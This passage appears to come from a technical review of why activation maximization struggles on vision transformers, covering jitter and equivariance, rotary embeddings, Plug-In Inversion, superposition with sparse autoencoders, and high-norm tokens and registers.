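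The argument so far assumes an objective that covers the whole image, such as a class score or a channel. If the objective is a neuron at a single position, a shift moves the feature away from that neuron, even in a perfectly equivariant network. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) reports this problem for the central neuron of each channel in a small convolutional network. With strong jitter, the finished image did not reliably excite the neuron. The recipe therefore reduced jitter from the default of 16 pixels to 4 in some middle blocks and to none in some early ones, which made the images somewhat less readable. So jitter can harm the feature in a convolutional network too, if the shift is large compared with the area the neuron covers.

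### Whether trained transformers are less equivariant

An architecture without built-in equivariance can still learn it. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured the equivariance of 410 trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer-style networks, which mix patches with learned matrices instead of attention.

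Their measure is the rate at which a network's output changes as the image begins to shift. For a classifier f it is, in simplified notation:

error = average over images of ‖ d/dt f(S_t x) ‖² / (number of outputs), at t = 0

Here t is the size of the shift, which can be a fraction of a pixel. A perfectly invariant classifier has an error of zero. For a layer whose output has a spatial layout, the calculation first shifts the output back, so the error includes only departures from equivariance.

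The error fell as test accuracy rose. Among networks of equal accuracy, Gruver and colleagues found no significant difference between convolutional networks and the other two types, and some transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks. Model size, the amount of training data and the training recipe all affected the error more than BlurPool, an architectural change designed to make convolutional networks more equivariant. Larger models had smaller errors, so by this measure jitter should disturb the feature less in very large models.

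Gruver and colleagues also measured how much of the error came from each type of layer. In ViTs the patch embedding contributed most, and layer normalization, the feed-forward parts and attention shared the rest about equally. In convolutional networks much of the error came from downsampling and nonlinear functions. The researchers trace these errors to aliasing. When a layer samples a pattern too fine for its grid, the pattern appears as a coarser one, and when the image shifts, this false pattern moves by the wrong distance or in the wrong direction. Since both architectures contain layers that do this, neither is fully equivariant in practice.

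Jitter shifts the image by whole pixels, usually several, so a measure based on tiny shifts may overstate ViTs' equivariance. Gruver and colleagues checked two other measures, with shifts of up to 10 pixels, and saw similar trends. *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021) reports that trained ViTs lost about as little accuracy as convolutional networks under shifts of up to 16 pixels.

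Two other studies are less favourable to transformers. *Demystify Transformers & Convolutions in Modern Image Deep Networks* (2022) compares ways of passing information between positions by shifting images up to 64 pixels and counting how often the predicted label stays the same. Convolution-type operations were the most stable, and attention across the whole image was the least stable. But halo attention, which restricts each token to its surroundings, was among the most accurate on shifted images, along with one of the convolution-type operations. This suggests that robustness to shifts depends more on the range of attention than on whether a model uses attention.

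Michaeli and Soudry counted a photograph as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every shift they tried. With shifts of up to 6 pixels that moved content out of view, a plain ViT-Base lost more accuracy than XCiT, Swin and CvT, three transformers with features borrowed from convolutional networks. With shifts of at most one pixel, it did better than all three. This fits the recutting argument, since shifting an image by a fraction of a pixel hardly changes what each patch contains. However, the test included no purely convolutional network, and it measured accuracy under the worst shift, whereas jitter averages over shifts.

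These measurements do not support the claim that trained ViTs are generally much less equivariant than convolutional networks, though ViTs may be somewhat less equivariant when the shift is several pixels long. Almost all of this evidence concerns final predictions on photographs, while activation maximization often targets inner units and usually starts from noise. Gruver and colleagues found that every type of network became less equivariant on images unlike its training data, such as medical scans, but the loss was about the same for ViTs and convolutional networks.

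Ghiasi and colleagues found that one feed-forward unit of a ViT-B/16 responded at patches showing pebbles but not at those showing a lizard. Responses stayed local in this way in every layer but the last. This is consistent with a unit's response moving with its feature, although they did not shift the images to check.

### Position information and rotary embeddings

Position embeddings are the other half of the architectural argument, and their effect depends heavily on training. *What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros et al., 2026) tested how well a linear formula could predict a patch's position in the image from its output vector. The test used 100 microscope images of materials with no natural top or bottom, so that their content would not reveal a patch's position, and was repeated on random noise. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 or below means the formula did no better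 than guessing the average position.

| Network | Training | Position encoding | Microscope images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | without labels | rotary | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Masked autoencoder, ViT-B | without labels | learned | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| DINOv2, ViT-B | without labels | learned | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| DeiT, ViT-B | class labels | learned | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| CLIP, ViT-B | captions | learned | 0.12 | −0.06 |
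| EVA02, ViT-B | supervised | rotary | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| ViT-B | class labels | learned | 0.07 | −0.05 |

The networks in the middle and lower rows with learned embeddings all start by adding a position to each patch, but those trained on labels or captions end up with almost no readable trace of it. Pawlowsky and colleagues also found channels in the DINO networks whose value rises steadily from one side of the image to the other, whatever the image shows. Activation maximization can't produce an informative image for such a channel, because the channel hardly depends on the image. But these channels can't explain the failures on ViTs trained with ImageNet labels, which make up most of the published comparisons. The test is also limited, because a network could respond differently to the same feature in different places even if the place can't be read from its output.

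Rotary position embeddings, which many recent transformers use, remove absolute position from the attention calculation. Instead of adding a vector to each token, the network groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If q and k are one such pair from a query and a key, written as complex numbers, and ω is the speed of rotation, their contribution to the attention score is:

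Re[ conj(e^(iωp₁) q) · e^(iωp₂) k ] = Re[ e^(iω(p₂ − p₁)) · conj(q) · k ]

With rotary embeddings, the score depends on the positions p₁ and p₂ only through their difference, so a 16-pixel shift, which raises both by one, leaves it unchanged. Michaeli and Soudry note that such relative schemes keep equivariance only for shifts by whole patches. A 5-pixel shift still changes the patches, so rotary embeddings don't provide equivariance to most of the shifts in jitter.

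Even for whole-patch shifts, the protection is incomplete. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a single attention layer to output each token's coordinates from a fixed random input, and it succeeded with rotary embeddings. The layer may have used the border, since a token at the left edge has no neighbours to its left, so relative distances can reveal where it is. DINOv3 and EVA02 are at opposite ends of the table although both have rotary embeddings, so a large network may or may not use this ability.

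Rotary embeddings also do well in vision for reasons that may have little to do with equivariance. In *A Circular Argument*, van de Geijn, Lüddecke and colleagues (2025) designed a version that deliberately breaks equivariance, and it trained at least as well as the equivariant versions. Another version, which kept equivariance but rotated all pairs at the same speed, beat ordinary learned embeddings but did worse than the other rotary methods. A network can therefore perform well without exact equivariance, so good accuracy does not show that a network has it.

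### Plug-In Inversion: one recipe for every architecture

If transformers needed different treatment from convolutional networks, settings tuned on one should fail on the other. *Plug-In Inversion*, by Ghiasi and colleagues, comes close to testing this. They chose all settings on an ordinary ResNet-50 and applied them unchanged to dozens of convolutional networks, ViTs and networks without attention or spatial convolutions.

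The method combines jitter with four other techniques:

- ColorShift multiplies each colour channel by a random factor between about 0.37 and 2.7 and then moves it up or down by a random amount. The search has to find shapes that raise the class score under any colouring.
- Ensembling averages the objective over up to 32 differently coloured copies of the image at each step.
- Centering starts with a small patch in the middle and extends it outwards by adding a border of noise.
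- Zoom starts at low resolution and enlarges the image in stages, so that the search settles the overall layout before the details.

For a final image of 224 by 224 pixels, the search begins with 28 by 28 pixels of noise. In the first of seven stages, the program enlarges this to 42 by 42 and adds a noise border to reach 56 by 56. It then takes 400 steps, each with a new shift and new colours. Each later stage does the same and adds 28 pixels to the width. The last stage enlarges the image to 210 by 210 and adds a border to reach 224 by 224. The search takes 2,800 steps in all and uses no penalty such as total variation.

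Centering is needed because of shift invariance. When Ghiasi and colleagues optimized an image for the class "Border Terrier" on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 without centering, most of the recognisable content drifted to the edges. A class score that is the same wherever the dog appears does not favor the middle of the image. Equivariance thus causes a problem in convolutional networks, even though its absence is the usual explanation for why activation maximization fails on transformers.

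Ghiasi and colleagues made one image per class from a ViT-B/32 and from a ResMLP-36, a network that mixes patches with learned matrices. They had a range of other networks classify the images, and they also computed the Inception score, which is higher when a separate classifier's answers are confident and vary across images. The baseline was DeepDream, which here means DeepInversion without its batch normalization penalty.

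| Source of the images | Method | Recognised by classifiers | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Plug-In Inversion | 77.0% | 28.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | DeepDream | 35.2% | 2.7 |
| ResMLP-36 | Plug-In Inversion | 49.2% | 6.8 |
| ResMLP-36 | DeepDream | 51.3% | 3.3 |

On the ViT, Plug-In Inversion improved recognition substantially over DeepDream. Every other classifier did better on the Plug-In Inversion images, and the ViT itself classified both sets perfectly. On ResMLP, recognition did not improve on average. Most classifiers did better with Plug-In Inversion, but a few did much better with DeepDream. ResMLP has separate mixing weights for every position, so its architecture guarantees even less equivariance than a ViT's. The result is consistent with shifts hurting such networks, but ViT-B/32 and ResMLP-36 differ in too many ways for one comparison to show that they do.

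The result is also weak evidence about jitter itself. Ghiasi and colleagues list jitter among the techniques that DeepDream and DeepInversion already used, so both sides of the comparison probably included it, in which case the gain on the ViT must come from something else in the recipe. Their ablations cover centering, zoom, ColorShift and ensembling, all on ResNet-50s, and none removes jitter. In their comparison of random transformations, ColorShift helped more than flips, crops, colour changes or conversion to greyscale.

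### No direct test in a transformer

No published experiment appears to compare activation maximization on a vision transformer with and without jitter while keeping everything else the same. Several recipes that include jitter produce patterned or readable images from the feed-forward neurons of ViTs. Ghiasi and colleagues use one, and *Transformer and Mixer Features*, a web page that covers ViT-B/32 and a ViT-L/16 with about 300 million parameters, uses another. These results show that jitter does not always destroy the feature, but not whether it helps.

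The closest thing to a test with and without jitter is the ablation by Fel and colleagues on FlexiViT, where the random transformations made the Fourier images more natural but lowered their class scores. Most of the high score apparently came from patterns that did not survive the transformations, which is what we would expect if jitter works. But the ablation removes all ten transformations at once, so it can't isolate the effect of jitter. FlexiViT is also an unusually favourable case, because training with patches of many sizes has probably made it less sensitive to how an image is cut.

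The crops in MACO are further indirect evidence that recutting patches does not disrupt the feature more than it disrupts the noise. A random crop, resized to fill the input, recuts every patch, moves its contents and changes their scale, which is harsher than a shift of a few pixels. Yet removing the crops damaged the FlexiViT images more than any other step in that ablation did.

Fel and colleagues also describe it as common knowledge that deeper networks need more and stronger transformations. They report that the Fourier method fails on modern architectures, including convolutional ones, no matter how many transformations they add. The failure therefore can't be due only to a lack of equivariance specific to transformers.

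A direct test would need three runs on the same ViT-B/16, with no jitter, with shifts of exactly 16 or 32 pixels, and with shifts of any size up to 32 pixels, plus a fourth run with shifts of any size on a ViT that uses rotary embeddings. The second run would change only each patch's position embedding, and the third would also move the patch boundaries. If jitter harms the feature, the images should get worse in one of these runs, and the run where this happens would show whether position or patch boundaries are responsible.

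## Superposition: units that respond to many things at once

The explanations based on weak priors and shifting patches both assume that the chosen unit detects one thing. Superposition would make that assumption false, because a network that stores its features as overlapping directions has polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The image that most excites such a neuron may not look like any one object, no matter how good the image prior is.

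### A neuron that reads two features

Suppose a neuron responds to beaks and, a little less strongly, to wheels:

n₁ = 0.8b + 0.6w

Here b and w are the strengths of the beak pattern and the wheel pattern in the image. An image has limited contrast to spend on the two. The energy of a pattern grows with the square of its strength, so the limit is b² + w² = 1. A second neuron in the same layer responds to the same features with other weights:

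n₂ = 0.6b − 0.8w

| Image | n₁ | n₂ | 0.8n₁ + 0.6n₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak only (b = 1, w = 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Wheel only (b = 0, w = 1) | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Both (b = 0.8, w = 0.6) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The mixed image excites n₁ more than a pure beak or a pure wheel, and no other mixture excites it more, so activation maximization on n₁ should produce a beak with a wheel laid over it. The last column is a direction in the layer instead of a neuron. It equals exactly b, and its best image is a clean beak.

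If two patterns can't occupy the same spot, each area has to show one or the other. The beak scores higher, 0.8 against 0.6, so a wheel appears only where the search happened to start close to one. The optimized image may then look clean but leave out half of what the neuron responds to.

Two features fit into two neurons without loss, so the example does not yet involve superposition. The features only lie at an angle to the neurons. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) lists both possible causes: there may be nothing that makes the network align its features with single channels, or the network may store more concepts than it has channels. Adding a third feature, fur, creates the second case. The network might place fur opposite the midpoint between beak and wheel, and the activation along the beak direction would then be b − 0.7f, where f is the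 strength of the fur. No direction in a two-neuron layer responds to beaks and ignores both other features. But fur and beaks seldom appear in the same patch, so the error rarely matters, and the best image for b − 0.7f is still a beak without fur.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of small artificial networks, predicts more polysemantic neurons where features are rarer. Floppy ears, for example, are rarer in photographs than edges. The paper notes that the share of polysemantic neurons in GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) rises with depth.

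If superposition causes the failures, the failed images should look more like jumbles of recognisable content than pixel noise, and they should become clean once a researcher replaces the neuron with a direction that has a single meaning. Recognisable content is less likely when a neuron mixes very many features. If a neuron weights 100 features at 0.1 each, the best image shows all of them at a tenth of full strength and scores 1.0, while any one feature alone at full strength scores 0.1. A hundred faint, overlapping patterns may well look like grain.

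### Attention entries and feed-forward neurons

In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi and colleagues found that the readability of the images depends heavily on which part of a ViT the unit comes from. In ViT-B/16, each patch token has 768 numbers, which the feed-forward part expands to 3,072. Maximizing single entries of the keys, queries and values produced mostly high-frequency, adversarial-looking patterns, and the images from early and deep layers looked alike. The feed-forward neurons, taken after the nonlinear function, gave readable images, with textures in the early layers and whole objects in the deep ones. Ghiasi and colleagues applied the method to 38 transformers, including DeiT and Swin, but they judged the images by eye and did not count successes and failures.

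They attribute the difference to crowding. They argue that a ViT packs so much into 768 numbers that each one has to serve many concepts, while the 3,072 numbers of the feed-forward part leave room to keep the concepts apart. Their failed examples partly fit this explanation. Images for the inputs of the attention layers were roughly meaningful in early layers, where there are fewer features to store, and harder to read in deeper ones.

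However, the two groups of units also differ in what the network does with them next. A query and a key matter only through their product, and rotating both in the same way leaves the product unchanged:

(Rq) · (Rk) = q · k

R is any rotation of the numbers within one attention head. Rotating both the queries and the keys by R would not change the network's behavior, so a feature has no reason to line up with one particular entry. The same holds for the values, because the matrix that follows them can undo any rotation. A single entry is therefore an arbitrary axis, like n₁ in the example before we added fur, and we should expect it to mix features even in a layer with enough dimensions to give each feature its own. The feed-forward neurons are different because the network applies its nonlinear function, GELU, to each number separately. Rotating the numbers first would change the result,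 so each neuron is an axis that matters to the computation.

The arithmetic of the feed-forward part also counts against a simple version of crowding. A neuron's activation is:

n = GELU(e · t + c)

Here t is the normalized token, a list of 768 numbers, e is a learned list of 768 weights, and c is a constant. GELU leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged, so maximizing the neuron amounts to maximizing e · t, which is a direction in the same 768-dimensional space that is too crowded under the superposition explanation. Keys, queries and values are also weighted sums of these 768 numbers. The space therefore contains at least some directions with readable images, and the problem with the attention entries may be the particular directions they correspond to.

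A researcher could test the two explanations against each other by applying a random rotation to the 3,072 feed-forward outputs and maximizing single entries of the result. The rotation keeps the number of dimensions the same, but each entry becomes a mix of neurons instead of a single neuron. If the images became unreadable, the nonlinearity would explain the finding at least as well as the extra dimensions.

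The optimization recipe also affects whether the images are readable. Ghiasi and colleagues add random noise to every pixel before each forward pass, with a standard deviation that falls from 0.5 to zero over 400 steps. Zimmermann and colleagues object that this amounts to a random search for images that strongly activate a neuron, and report that the images became unintelligible again when they removed or weakened the noise. "Random search" seems too strong, since every step still follows a gradient, and averaging over noisy copies is a normal way to weaken patterns that depend on exact pixel values. But the same neurons gave readable images with the noise and unreadable ones without it, so polysemantic neurons can't be the whole reason activation maximization fails in a ViT's feed-forward layers.

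Some units also look more mixed than they are. In a ViT trained on images and captions (CLIP), Ghiasi and colleagues found a feature whose optimized image resembles a disco ball. The photographs that excite it most show boomboxes, speakers, a record player and a performer, which look quite different but all relate to music. A polysemantic neuron and a neuron with one abstract meaning can respond most strongly to similar sets of photographs.

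### Whether larger networks are harder to read

Zimmermann and colleagues started from the hope that a larger network, which has more neurons, could give each feature its own neuron and so have less superposition. They studied nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, trained on between about a million and 400 million images. They picked 84 units from each network, first choosing a layer at random and then a unit within it. For the ViTs they used only feed-forward neurons, following Ghiasi and colleagues. Thirty participants judged each unit by choosing between two photographs.

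They optimized several images at once for each unit and added a bonus for differences between them, so that the images for a neuron that responds to both beaks and wheels could show both. For every unit, they looked for the largest bonus at which the images still excited the unit at least as much as any photograph did. They made these images only for the seven convolutional networks because they did not trust the available method for ViTs, so the study's comparison of optimized images with photographs does not cover transformers.

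With photographs as explanations, the ViT and ConvNeXt scored below GoogLeNet, but the differences between networks were small and mostly not statistically significant. Larger networks were no better, and the newest ones were perhaps slightly worse. With optimized images, the scores declined somewhat as classification accuracy rose, and GoogLeNet, the smallest network, was among the best. Neither result shows that size itself lowers the scores. Accuracy is not the same as size, and the method for making the images still came from work on GoogLeNet, apart from the number of steps and the bonus. Zimmermann and colleagues planned the study to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so it could easily have missed smaller ones. They also tested no network near the size of ViT-L/16, which has 307 million parameters.

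The study does not support the idea that units grow more mixed with depth. In most networks, a layer's depth hardly predicted how well people understood its units. In the two networks trained on 400 million captioned images, later layers tended to be easier to understand, with a rank correlation between depth and score of 0.64 for the ViT and 0.39 for the ResNet.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that participants in this test can sometimes pick the right photograph by elimination, without knowing what the unit detects. To measure this, the researchers replaced the strongly exciting pictures with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32. In the original study,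 they had scored 83 percent for the ResNet-50 and 80 percent for the ViT. Measured against these control scores, the order reverses, with the ViT about 27 points above its control and the ResNet-50 about 23.

### Whether transformers mix more meanings than convolutional networks

Superposition can explain why transformers in particular resist activation maximization only if their units are more polysemantic than those of convolutional networks. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) state in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* that transformer units are more polysemantic, but they cite other papers for this claim and did not measure it.

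One of the papers they cite does have a measurement. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) collects the images that excite a neuron most, turns each into a vector with a separate vision model and sorts the vectors into two groups. If V₁ and V₂ are the sums of the vectors in the two groups, the neuron's score is:

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(V₁, V₂)

A neuron that responds only to beaks gives two groups pointing the same way and a score near 0, while the beak-and-wheel neuron gives a higher score. Vision transformers were usually less interpretable in this work, but so were the smaller convolutional networks, and wider and more accurate networks had more neurons with a single meaning. That pattern fits crowding better than a special defect of attention. However, the separate model groups images by what they depict, so a neuron that responds to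 one texture on many kinds of object could wrongly count as polysemantic.

Other evidence is mixed. *PURE* (2024) applied a similar clustering to two ResNets and found signs that the smaller one, with 512 neurons in its penultimate layer, was less polysemantic than a deeper one with 2,048, whereas crowding predicts the reverse. The paper calls this only a potential indication and leaves comparisons between architectures to later work. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) compared two successive stages of one network and found channels in the later stage significantly more polysemantic, which agrees with the trend in GoogLeNet but not with the human scores of Zimmermann and colleagues. In *VisionLogic* (2025), a ViT tended to involve more units per visual concept than a ResNet did, although only in the examples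 shown. Spreading one concept over many units also differs from packing many concepts into one, because activation maximization would then give a partial image for each unit instead of a mixed one.

Nobody has shown convincingly that transformers are more polysemantic than convolutional networks of the same size and training. Existing measurements suggest that width, depth and training data affect polysemanticity, but the results conflict on the direction of some of these effects.

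### Maximizing single-meaning directions

The numerical example suggests a direct test, which is to find the clean directions and maximize those. Researchers usually look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to split a layer's activations into many directions with few of them active at once. In a common version, it computes:

z = TopK( W_enc (x − m) ), x̂ = W_dec z + m

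Here x is the layer's activation for one patch, W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, and m is a learned offset. The list z is much longer than x, for instance 7,680 numbers when x has 768, and TopK sets all but the k largest to zero. Training minimizes the difference between x and its reconstruction x̂. Each position in z is an SAE feature, and activation maximization can target it like any other unit.

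SAE features of ViTs seem easier to understand than neurons when people judge them from photographs. Kim and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of three ViTs, one trained on labels, one with captions and one without either. Raters who did not know whether they were looking at a neuron or a feature scored 640 examples per layer, and 16 people from outside the field repeated the exercise. Both groups found the features clearer in every layer. The experiment did not use activation maximization, so it supports only the idea that the neurons respond to many things. These neurons were also entries of the token vector. Like keys and queries, such entries have no nonlinear function of their own.

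A feature with one clear meaning can still be hard to maximize. Kim and colleagues describe a first-layer feature that detects L-shaped corners. It fires when the corner lies neatly within the patch grid but not when the same corner is split across several patches, so jitter would spoil the image of such a feature.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski came closest to the test, using Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images by removing noise over many steps. At each step, its network receives a number, the time-step, that indicates how much noise remains. The network combines convolutional and attention layers, so it is not a plain ViT. At one attention layer, they maximized either single channels or features of an SAE trained on that layer, at the time-steps where each unit was most active. They optimized the compressed version of the image that the model works on for 100 steps, starting from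 an image the model had generated while they amplified the same unit.

The raw channels behaved much as superposition predicts. Channel 25 produced a jumble of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur, and the images that activate it most showed dogs, cats and bears. Channel 1214 produced butterfly shapes at one time-step and noise that varied with the random start at the others. Several SAE features gave clearer results. Feature 10331 produced human figures at two of its three time-steps, and others produced roses, cables and the foam of a waterfall. Feature 9984 produced strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The images that activate it show many different subjects and share only a diagonal composition, which is hard to notice from the images alone.

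But searches that started from random noise, without the special starting image, undermine this explanation. All six SAE features in that test gave images that looked like noise, just as the raw channels did, so using a direction with a single meaning did not prevent the failure. The top-k cut may have contributed to the SAE features' failure. A feature outside the k largest has an activation of exactly zero and passes back no gradient, so a search that maximizes the value after the cut can't begin to improve the image. The raw channels have no such cut, so it can't explain their failure.

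Even the favourable part of the result has weaknesses. Amplifying a feature makes the generator draw something related to it, so the starting image may already contain some of what the final image shows. With a starting image, some raw channels also gave recognisable trees, flowers or wood. Szokalski and Modrzejewski amplified SAE features ten times as much as channels and used different penalties for the two. They judged all images by eye, and the four units they describe at length are examples from a single layer.

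The search also pushed SAE feature 9984 to 10.6, while the highest value the researchers observed in ordinary operation was 3 to 4. Channel 25 reached 14.3, compared with its usual 3 to 5. Both values are about three times the natural level, so having a single meaning does not keep a unit's optimized image close to anything the network normally processes.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026) compared 100 random neurons with 100 random SAE features in DINOv3, a large model trained without labels. They generated four images for each unit, and GPT-5.4 rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the images shared a concept. The neurons averaged 2.24 and the features 2.90. Only scores above 2.5 counted as successes, and 28 percent of the neurons and 74 percent of the features met that threshold.

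This is the clearest numerical sign that single-meaning units give more consistent images, but it does not concern the failure of activation maximization on transformers. The network was a convolutional version of DINOv3. A diffusion model guided by the unit's activation made the images, so they would tend to look natural for any unit. The ratings also measure how well four images match more than whether a search ends in noise. When the same team made images of SAE features with MACO, four human raters gave them an average of about 2.0, which on this scale means a weak or vague hint of a concept.

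SAE features of ViTs also vary greatly in clarity. Colin and colleagues trained SAEs on six ViTs. For each feature, they showed participants a MACO image, nine photographs and maps of where the feature fires. Participants then clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new photograph. Chance performance is a score of 50. Other participants described the features in words. The last column shows how similar their descriptions were, and higher numbers mean closer agreement.

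| Network | Training | Locating the feature | Agreement of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B/16 | class labels | 86 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | without labels | 71 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3, ViT-B/16 | without labels | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |

Five of these networks have the same basic design and nearly the same size, so the differences among them come mostly from training. The larger of the two label-trained networks did better, so there is again no sign that size does harm, at least in this range. Because every participant saw photographs along with the MACO image, the scores can't show how much the optimized images contributed.

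An SAE may also fail to find single-meaning directions. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, trained SAEs on the CLIP version of ViT-B/32 and found that good reconstructions needed more than 500 active features per patch, compared with a usual range of 12 to 74 per token for GPT-2 Small, a language model. When they forced the number down to 64 or 128, some features were still polysemantic. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels holds far more information than a word, which may explain part of the gap. But superposition works well only when few features are active together, which is hard to reconcile with 500 active at once in a token of 768 numbers.

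### Class scores

Failures on class scores are the hardest for superposition to explain. Training pushes each score up for one class and down for the rest, so class scores are the closest thing a classifier has to units with a single meaning, and finding them doesn't require an SAE. If mixed units caused the failures, class scores should be easy targets. Yet most of the failures with published numbers are on class scores, including those on ViT-L/16, where CLIP recognised 1.7 percent of the images.

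A weaker form of superposition can survive this. A class score may have one meaning and still depend on crowded layers below it, where many unrelated features overlap slightly with the right one. These overlaps are tiny but numerous. Assume that a layer of 1,024 numbers stores 10,000 features in random directions. The squared overlap between two such directions averages 1/1,024, and about half of the other features, some 5,000, overlap positively with the one that matters. With the contrast limit from the beak example, the best image divides its energy in proportion to the squared overlaps:

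share spent on unrelated features = (5,000/1,024) / (1 + 5,000/1,024) ≈ 0.83

About 83 percent of the image's energy would go into thousands of faint patterns unrelated to the class, and the result could easily look like noise. The nonlinear functions in real layers suppress many weak signals, so the true share should be lower. *Toy Models of Superposition* also tentatively suggests a link between superposition and adversarial examples.

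This version fits the SAE features that ended in noise when the search began from noise, but it no longer predicts that choosing a better unit will clean up the image, which is the prediction that made superposition testable. It also doesn't easily explain the gap that Görgün and colleagues found between ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16. Both models have tokens of 1,024 numbers and learned the same classes, so there is no obvious reason for one to be much more crowded than the other.

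## High-norm tokens in large vision transformers

Some vision transformers produce high-norm tokens, which are patch tokens with unusually long vectors. Activation maximization often sums a unit's activation over all patches, so a few of these tokens could dominate the sum. The optimization would then favor images that have little to do with what the unit normally detects. This is an inference from how the tokens behave, and the evidence that they exist is much stronger than the evidence that they spoil optimized images.

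### Which networks have them

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced odd spots in the attention maps of DINOv2, a family of ViTs trained without labels, to tokens with unusually high norms. The spots often lay on plain background. The norm, or length, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In DINOv2-g, the largest version, most tokens at the end of the network had norms between 0 and 100, but 2.37 percent had norms above 150. The high-norm tokens were roughly ten times as long as the others.

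The high-norm tokens began to stand out around layer 15 of 40 and appeared only after the first third of training. Of the six sizes of DINOv2 that Darcet and colleagues examined, only the three largest had them. The training method also mattered. OpenCLIP, trained on captions, and DeiT-III, trained on labels, had high-norm tokens at size B as well as size L, while DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, had none. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* also reports them in the smaller DeiT3-S, and finds at least as many in OpenCLIP-B as in the much larger OpenCLIP-H.

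Whether high-norm tokens appear also depends on the layer. Neither study found them at the output of DINOv2-B, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that after layer 8 of the same network, the largest patch-token norm was 57 times the median. The images were photographs from CIFAR-100, which are only 32 pixels wide. Enlarging them to the network's input size makes neighbouring patches unusually alike, which may have made such tokens more likely.

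### What the probes found

Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models, called probes, on single tokens from DINOv2-g to see what information each kind of token held.

| Task for the probe | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the patch's position (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Rebuilding the patch's pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Naming the ImageNet class of the whole image (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
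| Naming the aircraft in the whole image (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |

The high-norm tokens held less information about their own patch and more about the whole image than other tokens did. They mostly appeared on patches that closely resembled their four neighbours. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network learns to recognise patches that add little information and reuses their tokens to store and process global information.

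Darcet and colleagues therefore gave the network separate tokens for this purpose, called registers. These tokens have learned starting values and don't correspond to any patch. The network adds them to the sequence after the patch embedding and discards them at the end. When the researchers trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. For DINOv2, one register was enough to clear the attention maps. On the aircraft task, that register reached 71.1 percent, close to the 73.3 percent of the high-norm tokens in the same kind of network without a register, while the result for ordinary patch tokens hardly changed.

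Registers don't eliminate the long vectors. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in DINOv2-g with registers, the extreme values always occur in the same register, whereas in the ViT-L versions of CLIP and DINOv2 they occur in different patches from one image to the next. An objective that sums over patches excludes the register, so registers should remove any distortion of the sum, but other tokens can still attend to the long vector.

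### Where the long vectors come from

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, tracked the largest patch-token norm at each layer of OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. This norm rose suddenly in the feed-forward part of layer 6. Fewer than ten neurons there had consistently high activations on the high-norm tokens, and these neurons fired at all the high-norm positions in an image.

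For each of these "register neurons", Jiang and colleagues then copied the highest activation to a token of their choice and set the activation to zero everywhere else. The long vector moved to the chosen token. When they chose an extra blank token outside the image, which they call a test-time register, the patches no longer contained outliers, and the network needed no retraining. With a test-time register, DINOv2-L kept its ImageNet accuracy of 86.3 percent. Switching off the register neurons lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20 percent, so the network depends on the long vectors.

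Activation maximization probably can't explain the small set of register neurons in any large vision transformer. Jiang and colleagues argue that these neurons have a role independent of the image, which researchers can't discover by matching activations to image features. At best, an image optimized for such a neuron might show the kind of patch that the network treats as spare.

Why networks learn to produce high-norm tokens is still an open question. One theory, which *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reviews, starts from the softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights that must add up to one. An attention head with nothing useful to add therefore still has to attend to something. A token that attracts attention but passes on almost nothing would be a convenient target, and extreme activations would be a by-product. Consistent with this theory, Darcet and colleagues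 found that the high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP were clearly visible in the keys and queries but not in the values, which carry the content. However, the theory doesn't obviously explain why the high-norm tokens in DINOv2 hold so much information about the whole image.

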